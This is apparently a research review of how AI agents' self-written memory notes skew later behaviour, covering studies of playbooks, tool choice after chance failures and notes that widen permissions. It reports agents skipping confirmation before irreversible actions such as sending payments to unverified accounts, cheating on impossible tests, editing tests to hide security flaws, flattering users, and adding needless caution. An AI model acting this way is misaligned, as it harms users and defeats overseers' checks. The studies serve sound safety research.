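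ACE credited the wrong rule even though it told the reviewing model whether each task had passed, so inflated grades cannot explain this failure. Pham and colleagues also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole playbook after each batch and has the model judge its own success without seeing the result. With the larger Qwen model on AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet's playbooks averaged 83.1, while ACE's averaged 19.2 with pass-or-fail feedback.

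### Measuring what a lesson does

Pham and colleagues propose fixing this with randomised trials. A single lesson usually changes success too little to measure, so they sort each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and randomly include or leave out each block on every practice task. They estimate a block's effect as the average success with it minus the average without it, regardless of which other blocks are included. With 684 practice episodes, as on AppWorld, the standard error of that difference is at most about 4 points. That is small enough to easily detect a block that lowers success by 30 points, but not a lesson that lowers it by one.

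The method keeps the blocks with a positive effect, up to a total of 40% of the playbook's length. It shortens three separately written playbooks this way. It then tests the three shortened versions, the three originals and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and uses whichever option scores best. Its average score over 19 combinations of system, model and benchmark was 66.9, compared with 55.5 with the whole playbook, 54.1 with no playbook and 53.8 with blocks chosen using the system's own tags or usage counts.

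Most of that gain comes from testing whole playbooks. Picking the best of the three originals, or none, already scored 66.4, and testing individual blocks added half a point on average. Testing blocks added about 3 points when ACE's playbooks had grown for up to twice as many rounds. The method also needs practice tasks with known results, which many working agents don't have. When the researchers replaced the real result with a model's verdict, the method failed in both AppWorld settings they tried, even when the judge was a different model.

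*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that takes less compute and looks at one lesson and one decision. Its system, Anchor, has the model review a finished episode, pick up to five decisions that mattered, label each as a success to repeat or a failure to correct, and write a short hint about it. Anchor then returns to the saved moment of each decision and, without carrying out any action, computes the probabilities of the available actions with and without the hint in the context.

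Anchor first checks the size of the change using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. It keeps a hint about a success only if the divergence is at least 0.05 bits, which is about the change when one of two possible actions goes from 50% to 75%. A hint about a failure needs at least 0.12 bits, which is about the change when one of the two actions drops from 50% to 13%.

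Anchor then checks whether the hint changed the action probabilities in the right direction. A hint about a success must make the original action more likely and leave it as the top choice. A hint about a failure must make that action clearly less likely or make another action the top choice. This second check is needed because a large change could be in either direction. Among 2,785 hints from ALFWorld, most hardly changed the probabilities. Of the rest, some had the intended effect, but others made a successful action less likely or a failed one more likely. Yin and colleagues do not report how common each case was.

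Most of the improvement came from the direction check. On 402 new ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 61.2% of the time without memory and 73.4% with every hint stored. Filtering hints by size alone raised the success rate to 74.9%, and adding the direction check raised it to 96.3%. Many of the stored hints had evidently had the opposite of their intended effect.

Anchor checks whether a hint agrees with the model's verdict on a decision, but not whether that verdict is correct. In the truncated export, the model would label the settings as a success, the hint would make the agent more likely to use them again, and Anchor would keep the hint. In ALFWorld, the model at least received feedback on the episode before it labelled anything. The ALFWorld test also compares only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it would miss a hint that sends the agent to the wrong object.

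### The direction of the push

In the terms used earlier, lenient grading is a directional push towards self-trust. In the BIRD experiment, the agent's false approvals far outnumbered its false rejections, and the intervention shows that the stored grades affected what it did next. The push probably comes at least partly from the model, because making the same model an adversarial judge barely improved the grades. An agent with an inflated record would naturally check its work or ask for help less often, but this is an inference, since none of these studies measured it.

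The AppWorld rules suggest a second bias, towards whatever the agent believes its grader rewards. The reviewing model wrote rules to satisfy a checker it had to imagine when it saw only pass or fail, but not when it saw the results of the individual tests. All three models in the study, from two developers, wrote such rules under pass-or-fail feedback, so the direction of the bias here seems to depend more on the feedback than on the model. This evidence covers only one family of rules on one benchmark. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the smaller Qwen model's harmful rules were biased the other way, towards excessive caution. They made the agent check products again or abandon them, and with the worst block included, it completed a purchase in 27.0% of episodes instead of 38.5%.

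A record can become too favourable even without lenient grades, if the agent credits its method for a lucky success, records an interrupted command as a confirmed result, or learns a shortcut from an episode that earned a reward.

All of these experiments measured task success, and a false belief is enough to explain their results. The BIRD agent trusted bad examples because they were labelled as good, and it did better when the researchers corrected some of the labels. The AppWorld agent was wrong about what the benchmark required. None of the experiments tested whether such a memory changes what an agent favours on unrelated tasks.

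## Do bad experiences weigh more in an agent's notes than good ones?

An agent's record can be too favourable overall and still give a few failures too much influence. Even an agent that grades itself leniently recognises some failures, and will probably mark an export that ends in an error message as one. That failure can then count for too much, either because the agent is more likely to write about it than about a comparable success, or because a note about it affects later choices more than a note about the success would.

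### What models keep when they retell a story

Psychologists study the first of these effects with transmission chains, in which each person retells a short story from the previous person's version and the researchers see which details survive. *From Storytelling to Facebook* used 1,080 participants in chains of three. Half of the chains began with a story containing a negative, disgusting or threatening detail, and the other half with the same story containing a neutral detail instead. For example, in the disgusting version of a story about a hospital outbreak, the likely source of the infection was contaminated faeces. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, such chains have favoured negative information over positive.

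Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT summarise the same sort of material. They counted which pieces of the original survived, and ChatGPT, like people, favoured the negative ones. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also considered what the retellers added, and had 1,068 people rate the emotion in the retellings. The rated emotion in ChatGPT's versions stayed stable. Both results could be right if ChatGPT keeps specific negative details and balances them with new material. For an agent, the details may matter more than the tone. A note that keeps "the export failed" and adds an encouraging sentence is balanced in tone, but a later session may still act on the failure.

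Models can make a text either more or less negative when they summarise it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), models turned neutral news interviews into negative summaries in 7.3 to 8.6% of cases, but they turned negative interviews into neutral summaries at least as often. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6 to 7% for most of the models and 21% for a small one. A summary that loses praise is less positive than its source even if it doesn't exaggerate any complaints.

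These experiments used older models, and the models were retelling other people's stories. An agent's notes concern things that happened to the agent itself.

### Six rejections and no explanation

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen gave agents bad experiences of their own. Their February 2026 blog post, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, describes 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had it summarise a technical document under a strict rubric.

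Hall and colleagues varied four conditions independently. In the easy version of the task, a manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear feedback. In the hard version, the manager sent adequate work back for five or six rounds and said only that it still didn't fully meet the rubric. The manager was either respectful or curt. Half of the models were told that poor performers might be shut down and replaced. After the task, each model learned how its pay compared with that of the other workers. Pay was equal, depended on performance, depended on a coin flip, or favoured a system operated by a human. The 32 combinations had an average of 115 sessions each.

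Each model then answered a survey about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, merit, and what companies owe to AI systems, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After hard work, the models expressed less faith in the system. The shift was 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, and was largest for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring".

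The effect looks bigger in standardised terms. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Sonnet had the largest effect, with a d of −0.6. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random session with hard work would score lower than a random session with easy work about 66% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this medium to large, following a convention from research on people. People probably differ from one another much more than repeated sessions of one model do, and when answers hardly vary, a shift of a few tenths of a point is enough for a large d.

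The result is unlikely to be due to chance. Hall and colleagues ran the experiment three times with Sonnet and once with each of the other models. If the five runs were the same size, each had 736 sessions, and the standard error of d within each run was about 0.07.

After hard work, Sonnet's answers also showed more support for redistribution and unions, more criticism of inequality, and more agreement that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models showed no such differences. Pay and the manager's manner had no large effect on any model.

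It is less clear which part of the hard work caused the shift, because the hard sessions combined more rounds, more failures and less useful feedback. The models learned about their pay only after the task, so unfair pay had less opportunity to affect their answers. They encountered the manager's tone during the work, but it made little difference, which suggests that unpleasant language alone is not enough to cause the shift. Hall suggests in ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) that repeated rejection without guidance pushes a model into the persona of someone in a very unpleasant workplace.

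The experiment also can't show whether bad work had a larger effect than good work, because it compared hard work only with easy work. Suppose a model that had done no work would score 4.0 on legitimacy. Scores of 3.7 after hard work and 4.0 after easy work would mean that only the bad experience mattered, while scores of 4.0 and 4.3 would mean that only the good one did. The difference between hard and easy work is 0.3 in both cases.

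### Notes from a hard job, read in an easy one

Without notes, the shift would end with the session. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues had agents work under the same conditions and then write a note for a future instance. New agents read the notes and did the easy version of the work, but notes from hard work still made their political attitudes more radical on average.

Almost all of the notes described the working conditions but few mentioned politics, so a filter that removed political statements from an agent's memory would have missed most of them. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that its reader should "remember the feeling of having no voice". ThePrint quoted that line and the advice after it, to look for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue". It left out the next sentence, where Gemini wrote that if no such mechanisms existed, its successor should "simply execute the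 task as given".

The request for the note probably influenced what the agents wrote. It asked for "the most important things you noticed, learned, or realized during this session" and said the future instance would work in a different setting. Tips about the rubric aren't much use in a different setting, so the agents had little left to write about except their experience of the work. ReasoningBank asks for strategies instead, which leaves less room for complaints. Hall and colleagues defend their design by arguing that agents already write files of skills for later sessions and that operators are unlikely to read those files closely. This is a good reason to study such files, but it doesn't show that agents would record grievances in an ordinary skills file.

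The follow-up is preliminary, as its authors say. Even if all 320 sessions had been used to read notes, with half reading each of two kinds, the standard error of d would have been 0.11, and an effect smaller than about 0.2 would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The actual comparison was less precise because some of the sessions were used to write the notes.

Surveys also don't measure how an agent acts. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that earlier studies usually told models explicitly how to act, which leaves it unclear whether the models acted on their own preferences or followed instructions. Hall and colleagues argue that an agent's attitudes could matter when it decides an insurance claim or ranks job applicants, and that an agent that considers the system unfair might shirk or sabotage its work. They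 plan to test this but have so far measured only what the models say.

The models may also be playing a role. They learn from a great deal of human writing about bad jobs, so they may complain as people do when given one. Hall and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that a persona has practical consequences whether or not the attitudes are genuine. That is true if the persona affects decisions. How much it matters then depends on how long the persona lasts, and the follow-up shows only that a note can bring it back in one later session with similar work.

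Some of the models' writing identified the situation as a study. Pointless rejections followed by a questionnaire about unions make the hypothesis fairly easy to infer, so a model could have inferred it and given the expected answers. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far the results apply to real work. Hall has since started more controlled follow-up studies in isolated software environments, which he described to ThePrint as "windowless Docker prisons".

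In June 2026, ThePrint reported that the results were awaiting publication, and neither a full paper nor an independent replication seems to have appeared since. Hall and colleagues also warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from one early study about the direction of such shifts.

### When a good decision fails by chance

Nakayashiki's experiment, outlined earlier, measured a choice instead of an attitude, and tested lucky successes as well as unlucky failures. It used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools that cost the same. In the logs, which covered each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%. In one example, the better tool succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which would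 not be a reason to switch tools.

For every task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run, in which one of two tools either succeeded or failed. Each model wrote a lesson from each version using ReasoningBank's released instructions. A fresh session, with the log, the previous run's result and one note in its context, then chose a tool. Nakayashiki publicly deposited a timestamped protocol before the main run, so the choice of analysis could not depend on the results. The main run produced 90,084 valid answers.

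The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool, averaged over the eleven models.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A model might avoid a tool just because it failed last time, with or without a lesson. Nakayashiki removes that effect with a difference-in-differences. The first difference is how much more often a model with the lesson chose the worse tool after a failure of the better tool than after a success. The second is the same comparison for a model with the irrelevant note. Subtracting the second from the first gives the part of the effect that depends on the lesson, in percentage points:

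$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The same calculation for a lucky success of the worse tool gives

$(0.4 - 0.0) - (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.2$

with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. A lesson from bad luck therefore led some models away from a good tool, while a lesson from good luck hardly ever led them to repeat a bad choice.

The lesson had this effect only when the model was also told about the failure. When a model read the same lesson but learned that the better tool had succeeded last time, it chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of reading about the failure a second time. Nakayashiki suggests testing a note that records the failure without interpretation or advice.

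The table also suggests that the mistake would be brief under these conditions. After a run with the worse tool, whether it succeeded or failed, models with a lesson from that run chose the better tool at least 99.6% of the time, so an agent that switched away from the better tool would probably return after one run. In the example above, the better tool fails in about 16% of runs. If 11.6% of those failures led to one run with the worse tool, the agent's overall success rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. However, each model in the experiment had a reliable log and only one lesson. An agent without a log, or with lessons from several failures, might avoid the better tool for much longer, but nobody has tested this with the same design.

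### When one failure might be a sign of another

In half the tasks, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the rest, so about four-fifths of the total effect came from tasks without the statement.

The statement matters because it determines whether switching is an error. If failures are independent, the last failure is almost no evidence about the next run, and choosing the worse tool is a clear mistake. If failures can cluster, the better tool may still be broken. Assuming a continuing fault would make the better tool in the example fail for certain and leave the other unaffected, switching would be sensible if the chance of such a fault were above 28%. That is a high probability for a tool that the model has just seen described as operational today,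 with a log that has been stable for months. Still, a model that switches in this case is making a doubtful judgement rather than ignoring a stated fact.

Models with the irrelevant note had the same information and almost never switched, even in the tasks without the statement. The lesson therefore made some models stop using the tool after an ambiguous failure. Nakayashiki counts only the 4.2 points as clear errors. The two halves also contained different tasks, so comparing them does not directly test the statement's effect.

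### Why some models were unaffected

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions used to calculate the 11.2 points. With no wrong choices in about 256 tasks, their true rate after an unlucky failure could still be as high as about 1.4%. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose the worse tool in 5.1% and 3.1% of tasks after the unlucky failure, but neither effect passed the stricter of the protocol's two statistical tests. For the remaining six models, the effect ranged from 10.5 to 35.2 points.

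The averages for each model don't show that lessons do more harm when they name the worse tool as an alternative. Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons about the better tool's failure, more often than any other model, and was unaffected. Grok 4.7 never named it and still showed an effect of 10.5 points. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 described the failure as expected variation, occurring in roughly one run in eight, and advised keeping the tool with the better record.

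Each model read only the lessons it wrote. The three unaffected models may have written better lessons or read theirs more critically. Having them read lessons by Qwen 3.8 Max, the model with the largest effect, would help show which.

### Two changes to the writing instruction

Nakayashiki also tried two ways of changing what the models wrote. One was to add three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions. They told the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, not to treat one outcome as evidence for or against it, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The addition lowered the average rate of wrong choices after an unlucky failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

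The other change replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single neutral one, which also instructed the model to report when nothing needed to change. The average rate fell to 3.1%. The table lists the six models with clear effects, from highest rate to lowest. With an irrelevant note, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 4.3% of cases and the other five never did.

| Model | Released instructions | With three added sentences | Single instruction |
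|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

By the protocol's rule, the three added sentences reduced the harm for three of the six models, and the single instruction reduced it for five. Neither helped Mistral Large 4. Even with the three sentences in its instructions, Mistral once wrote that a lock timeout, a common database error, was a signal to switch tools immediately. In its next session, it cited that lesson and chose the worse tool.

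Every failure in the experiment was bad luck, so both changes may be less safe than they look. An agent that ignored all failures would have scored perfectly. In real work, tools break, and an agent encouraged to change nothing might keep using a broken one. Nakayashiki did not test whether the changes also stop agents from learning about real faults.

### Does the lean come from the model or the instruction?

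Nakayashiki suspects that ReasoningBank's failure instruction encourages a change of action. If so, that could explain why bad luck had an effect and good luck did not. *Phantom guardrails* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Nakayashiki cites, lends this some support. It found that models that propose improvements to the software around an agent added protections against failures that had never happened. They did this when, among other conditions, their instructions presupposed failures.

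In the table, changing only the instruction made a large difference for some models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 went from 12.5% to 0.4%. On average, the new instruction removed about three-quarters of the lesson's effect. It was worded more neutrally than the original and also permitted models to change nothing, so the improvement may owe as much to that permission as to the wording.

The effect also depends on the model. Under identical instructions, it was zero for three models and 35 points for another. With the single instruction, which treats success and failure alike, some of the difference between bad and good luck remained, with an effect of 2.7 points after the unlucky failure and about zero after the lucky success. This is the best evidence of a negative tendency in the models themselves, but it is weak because Mistral Large 4 alone made 39 of the 86 wrong choices that remained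 after an unlucky failure. The scripts also weren't perfectly matched, since the agent gave a reason when it picked the better tool but not when it picked the worse one.

In the work-conditions experiment, the request for a note did not mention failure, but agents with hard work still wrote about it and passed on some of its effect. So an agent can record a bad experience without being told to look for faults. But agents with easy work also wrote about their conditions, and the experiment had no neutral comparison to show which kind of note had more influence.

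Researchers have not established that agents' notes generally lean negative. One registered experiment provides good evidence that lessons from chance failures can push an agent away from a good tool, while lessons from chance successes do not push it towards a bad one. This effect was clear in six of eleven models, was much larger when the log was ambiguous, and mostly disappeared when the instruction changed. The evidence suggests that the instruction was the larger cause for most of those six models, but for Mistral Large 4 it suggests the larger cause was the model itself. To find out whether bad experiences weigh more in general, researchers would need to give agents equally good and bad episodes, use neutral wording to ask for notes, and compare the agents' later choices with those of agents without notes.

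## How does a single episode become a standing rule?

A note can mislead an agent even when nothing in the episode went wrong. Suppose a user asks the office agent to delete the temporary copies that an export left behind. The agent asks whether to go ahead, and the user says it doesn't need to check. The agent deletes the files, as the user wanted, and writes "The user does not want to be asked for confirmation." In a later session, the agent reads this note just before changing the bank account that receives the company's payments, and may make the change without asking.

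An agent that draws a lesson from a chance failure misjudges what happened. An agent can also understand an episode correctly but lose the limits of what it learned. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 for this second error. Every interaction that produced a note was harmless, and nobody tampered with the notes.

### What the episode supports and what the note covers

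The scope of a permission, preference or procedure is the set of situations where it applies. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations in which the agent's history H justifies acting on it, sc(m) for the situations that the wording of the memory m covers, and sc<sub>π</sub>(m) for the situations in which the agent π acts on m.

An agent overgeneralises at write time if its note covers situations that the history does not:

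$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$

It overgeneralises at read time if it acts on the memory in a situation x that neither the history nor the note covers:

$x \in \mathrm{sc}_{\pi}(m), \quad x \notin \mathrm{sc}(H), \quad x \notin \mathrm{sc}(m)$

The note about confirmation is a write-time error, because the user was talking about temporary files. If the agent had written "no need to ask before deleting temporary copies of exports" and then changed the bank account without asking, the error would have come at read time.

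Omitting one condition from a note can extend it to contexts where following it does harm. Suppose acting without asking is right in the context c₀, where the agent learned it, and harmful everywhere else. If the note names both the action and its context, sc(m) contains only c₀, but if it is shortened to the action alone, sc(m) contains every context.

An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with the full note, which limits the action to temporary files (context c₀). The shortened note omits that condition, so the agent's rate of harmful actions becomes P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that it is in any other context. If temporary files account for 5% of its actions, that rate is 95%. Both notes record the same action, which is still correct for temporary files. An agent can also lose such a condition later, when it rewrites its notes.

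Real agents don't follow notes exactly, so Liang and colleagues also gave some sessions the raw transcript instead of a note. A transcript is the history itself, so its scope can't be too broad. If an agent misbehaves after reading one, the agent overgeneralised while reading it.

### Permission to skip a question

Each model first did 20 small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When it asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with one of six replies, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and wrote a note. Pairing every chore with every reply gave 120 episodes per model.

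A fresh session of the same model then received one note and a simulated task with much more at stake. A model acting as judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. In 200 of the 300 later tasks, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. The agent had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent skipped the question or the check.

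Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in under 1% of episodes. With notes, the rate was 66 to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35 to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the group of tasks. After deleting some benchmark results, Sonnet 4.6 wrote in a note that the user did not "want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)". In each of ten runs with this note, it sent about 1.2 million dollars in payments to an unverified account, which it did in none of the ten runs without the note.

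All the chores involved code, but the notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. On tasks where the agent should have asked a question, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 79% of everyday episodes and 81% of coding episodes. The notes also stopped agents from running checks on their own, even though the user had objected only to interruptions.

A single episode can become a standing rule even if the user never waives confirmation. In one variant, the user asked for a chore and added "you should prioritize speed here". Only 32 of the 575 notes from these sessions tied the priority to that one task, and most turned it into a lasting goal. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51 to 72% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 13 to 28%.

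A model measured how far the permissions had widened by comparing 599 of the notes from the Claude models with the original exchanges. It used a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion (0) to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people (4). It rated 93% of the notes broader than what the user had said, by two levels on average. Two other models repeated the ratings and agreed to within one level on at least 94% of the notes. One level is a wide margin on a five-level scale, but the average shift was larger.

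Liang and colleagues chose every later task so that the note would not fit it. Their rates therefore measure how often an agent misapplies a note in such a situation, not how often such situations come up in ordinary use. The sessions were also short, and each loaded its one note automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to pick from hundreds.

### Requests for kindness and requests for rigour

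A permission can push an agent only towards acting, but requests about feedback, which Liang and colleagues also tested, can push it either way. In some conversations, the user described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness. In others, the user described a setback caused by feedback that had missed errors, and was tired of being reassured. Each model wrote ten notes of each kind. In fresh sessions, the models then judged mathematics, arguments and poems that the user presented as their own.

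| Notes came from | What the model did later | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for kindness | Missed an error in the user's mathematics | Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 21.8% |
| Requests for kindness | Missed a fallacy in the user's argument | Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Requests for kindness | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Requests for rigour | Found a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60.5% |
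| Requests for rigour | Preferred the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

The users had asked for real errors to be caught and these arguments had none, so the false criticism did not follow from their request. With notes, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also faulted between 46% and 65% of the arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. However, this test used only 40 arguments and relied on Sonnet 4.6 to classify the reviews. The notes had much smaller effects when the models graded olympiad proofs, a test that needed no judge. Notes from requests for rigour lowered the grades of strong proofs by at most 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3.

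Both conditions used the same models, the same neutral instruction to keep a note and the same general kind of later task. Only the user's message differed, and it moved the models' judgements in opposite directions. The direction of the shift therefore comes from the episode, and averaging over both kinds of user could hide it.

The requests for rigour shifted judgements against the user in all 15 combinations of model and task, while the requests for kindness shifted them towards the user in only 14 of 20. One reason for the difference may be that 92% of the notes about rigour contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with about 48% of the notes about kindness.

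### Repairs that were right the first time

In the last experiment, the agents learned a procedure. Each model did ten small programming jobs in which the code was correct and locked but one of its tests was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The model kept a note across the ten sessions.

Liang and colleagues then used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass them only by cheating. Without notes, both Sonnet models and both Opus models cheated in 28 to 30% of runs. Notes raised the rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8 (from 29% to 74%). The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, rose only from 18% to 19%.

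The notes affected Fable 5 somewhat more than this suggests, because runs that reached a limit of 300 messages counted as honest, and the notes changed how many runs reached it. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate of cheating rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 60% to 95%.

In one run, Opus 4.8 overgeneralised from its notes when it read them. It first observed, correctly, that the notes were about a different repository. After its submission failed, it decided that the task matched the notes exactly, and it cheated.

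### Separating the recording from the experience

An agent with a note has both had an experience and written about it, while an agent without one has done neither. Another 50 tasks help separate these two differences. They reverse the earlier tasks, so the test is correct and the locked code is a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gives unknown users administrator rights. The agent should leave the test alone and report the problem. Liang and colleagues measured how often it instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect.

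Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 0.032 of episodes with no memory, 0.008 with the transcripts of its ten repair jobs, and 0.823 with its own note about them. The transcript rate minus the no-memory rate is the effect of the experience:

$0.008 - 0.032 = -0.024$

The note rate minus the transcript rate is what recording added:

$0.823 - 0.008 = 0.815$

Reading ten full sessions of changing tests did not make Sonnet 5 more likely to hide a defect. The increase came entirely from its summary of those sessions. The table gives the same calculation for all five Claude models, with the last two columns in percentage points.

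| Model | No memory | Transcripts | Note | Effect of experience | Added by recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% | −2.4 | +81.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% | −3.0 | +67.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% | −4.0 | +40.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% | +33.7 | +33.3 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.0 | +5.3 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the experience and the recording contributed equally. Fable 5's row is hard to interpret because a safety filter ended 91% of its sessions with transcripts, and those sessions count as harmless.

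The transcripts may have been safer because they include the reason for each repair: the code had been changed deliberately and the test was out of date. An agent that reads this can see that a broken permission check is a different case. The notes tended to keep the procedure and present the locked code as authoritative. In one run, Opus 4.7 recognised the security flaw, hid it anyway and wrote that this was its usual pattern.

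The habit formed in fewer than ten sessions. After a single repair, Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of the defects and Sonnet 5 hid 54%.

These figures are less precise than they look. Each rate with notes comes from 600 episodes but only six notes, so one forcefully worded note can change it a lot. That may be why the share of defects Opus 4.8 hid rose from 8% after five repairs to 41% after ten, then fell to 18% after fifteen. The subtraction also captures the effects of every difference between a note and a transcript, including the fact that a few lines of advice, whatever their scope, are easier to act on than ten sessions of logs.

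The results of the permission experiment are more mixed. The next table shows them for the 200 tasks in which the agent should have asked the user, averaged over everyday life and coding.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note | Effect of experience | Added by recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% | +32.9 | +46.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% | +16.5 | +36.5 |
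| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% | +3.2 | +27.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | +14.5 | −0.1 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | +1.4 | +2.7 |

Keeping full transcripts instead of notes does not reliably prevent unsafe actions. For Opus 4.8, the transcript did as much harm as the note. The same was true of other models on one type of task, in which the agent applies a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which is harmful. On these tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory, and both Opus models did slightly worse with the transcript. On the remaining tasks, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues cannot explain the difference.

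The experiments suggest that an episode determines how an agent's later behavior changes, while the note about it usually determines by how much. Being told not to ask makes agents act sooner. Where transcripts had a clear effect, notes from the same sessions had an effect in the same direction, usually a larger one. The feedback experiment had no transcripts, so it can't show how much of its effect came from recording.

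### Why a narrow note can still do harm

The ratings of scope hardly predicted which notes were dangerous. Agents acted unsafely in 79% of episodes with notes at level 2 or below, and in 86% with notes at level 4. A reviewer who deleted only the broadly worded notes would therefore leave dangerous ones behind.

The results for GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. Only 15% of its notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models. It also tied its notes about the request for speed to the task more often, in 22% of them compared with 6% for the Claude models. Still, the notes about speed raised its rate of unsafe actions in all four groups of tasks, for example from 15% to 31% in one and from 7% to 29% in another. Transcripts of the same sessions barely changed the rate.

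Whether a note states a rule at all may matter more than how broad the rule looks to a judge. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already held a long description of the user's hobbies, fewer of its new notes stated a rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that did state a rule still led to unsafe actions about 80% of the time, so the others must have been much safer. This pattern was clear only in Sonnet 4.6.

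Liang and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing notes has to test how agents use them. They did not test the newest Claude models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which were unaffected by the lessons those models drew from chance failures.

### What agents decide is worth saving

So far the agents had a clear instruction or procedure to record, but they also make lasting entries out of casual remarks. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had a simulated user chat with five inexpensive models about something ordinary, such as organising a garage, and mention being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote down anything worth remembering. Three models recorded the remark every time, GPT-6 Luna did so in 99% of episodes, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78%. Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", and added advice to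 be gentle and reassuring.

In a later session, the user asked an unrelated practical question, for instance where to put a generator out of the rain. Two judges checked whether the answer left out something the user needed to know, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. Four of the five models left out such a point more often with the notes than with neutral memory, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But much of this increase came from having had any earlier chat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed a critical point in 16% of answers with neutral memory, 27% after the chat without the remark and 29% after the chat with it. Although the models nearly always turned the remark into a trait, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase over the same chat without the remark, at 8 points.

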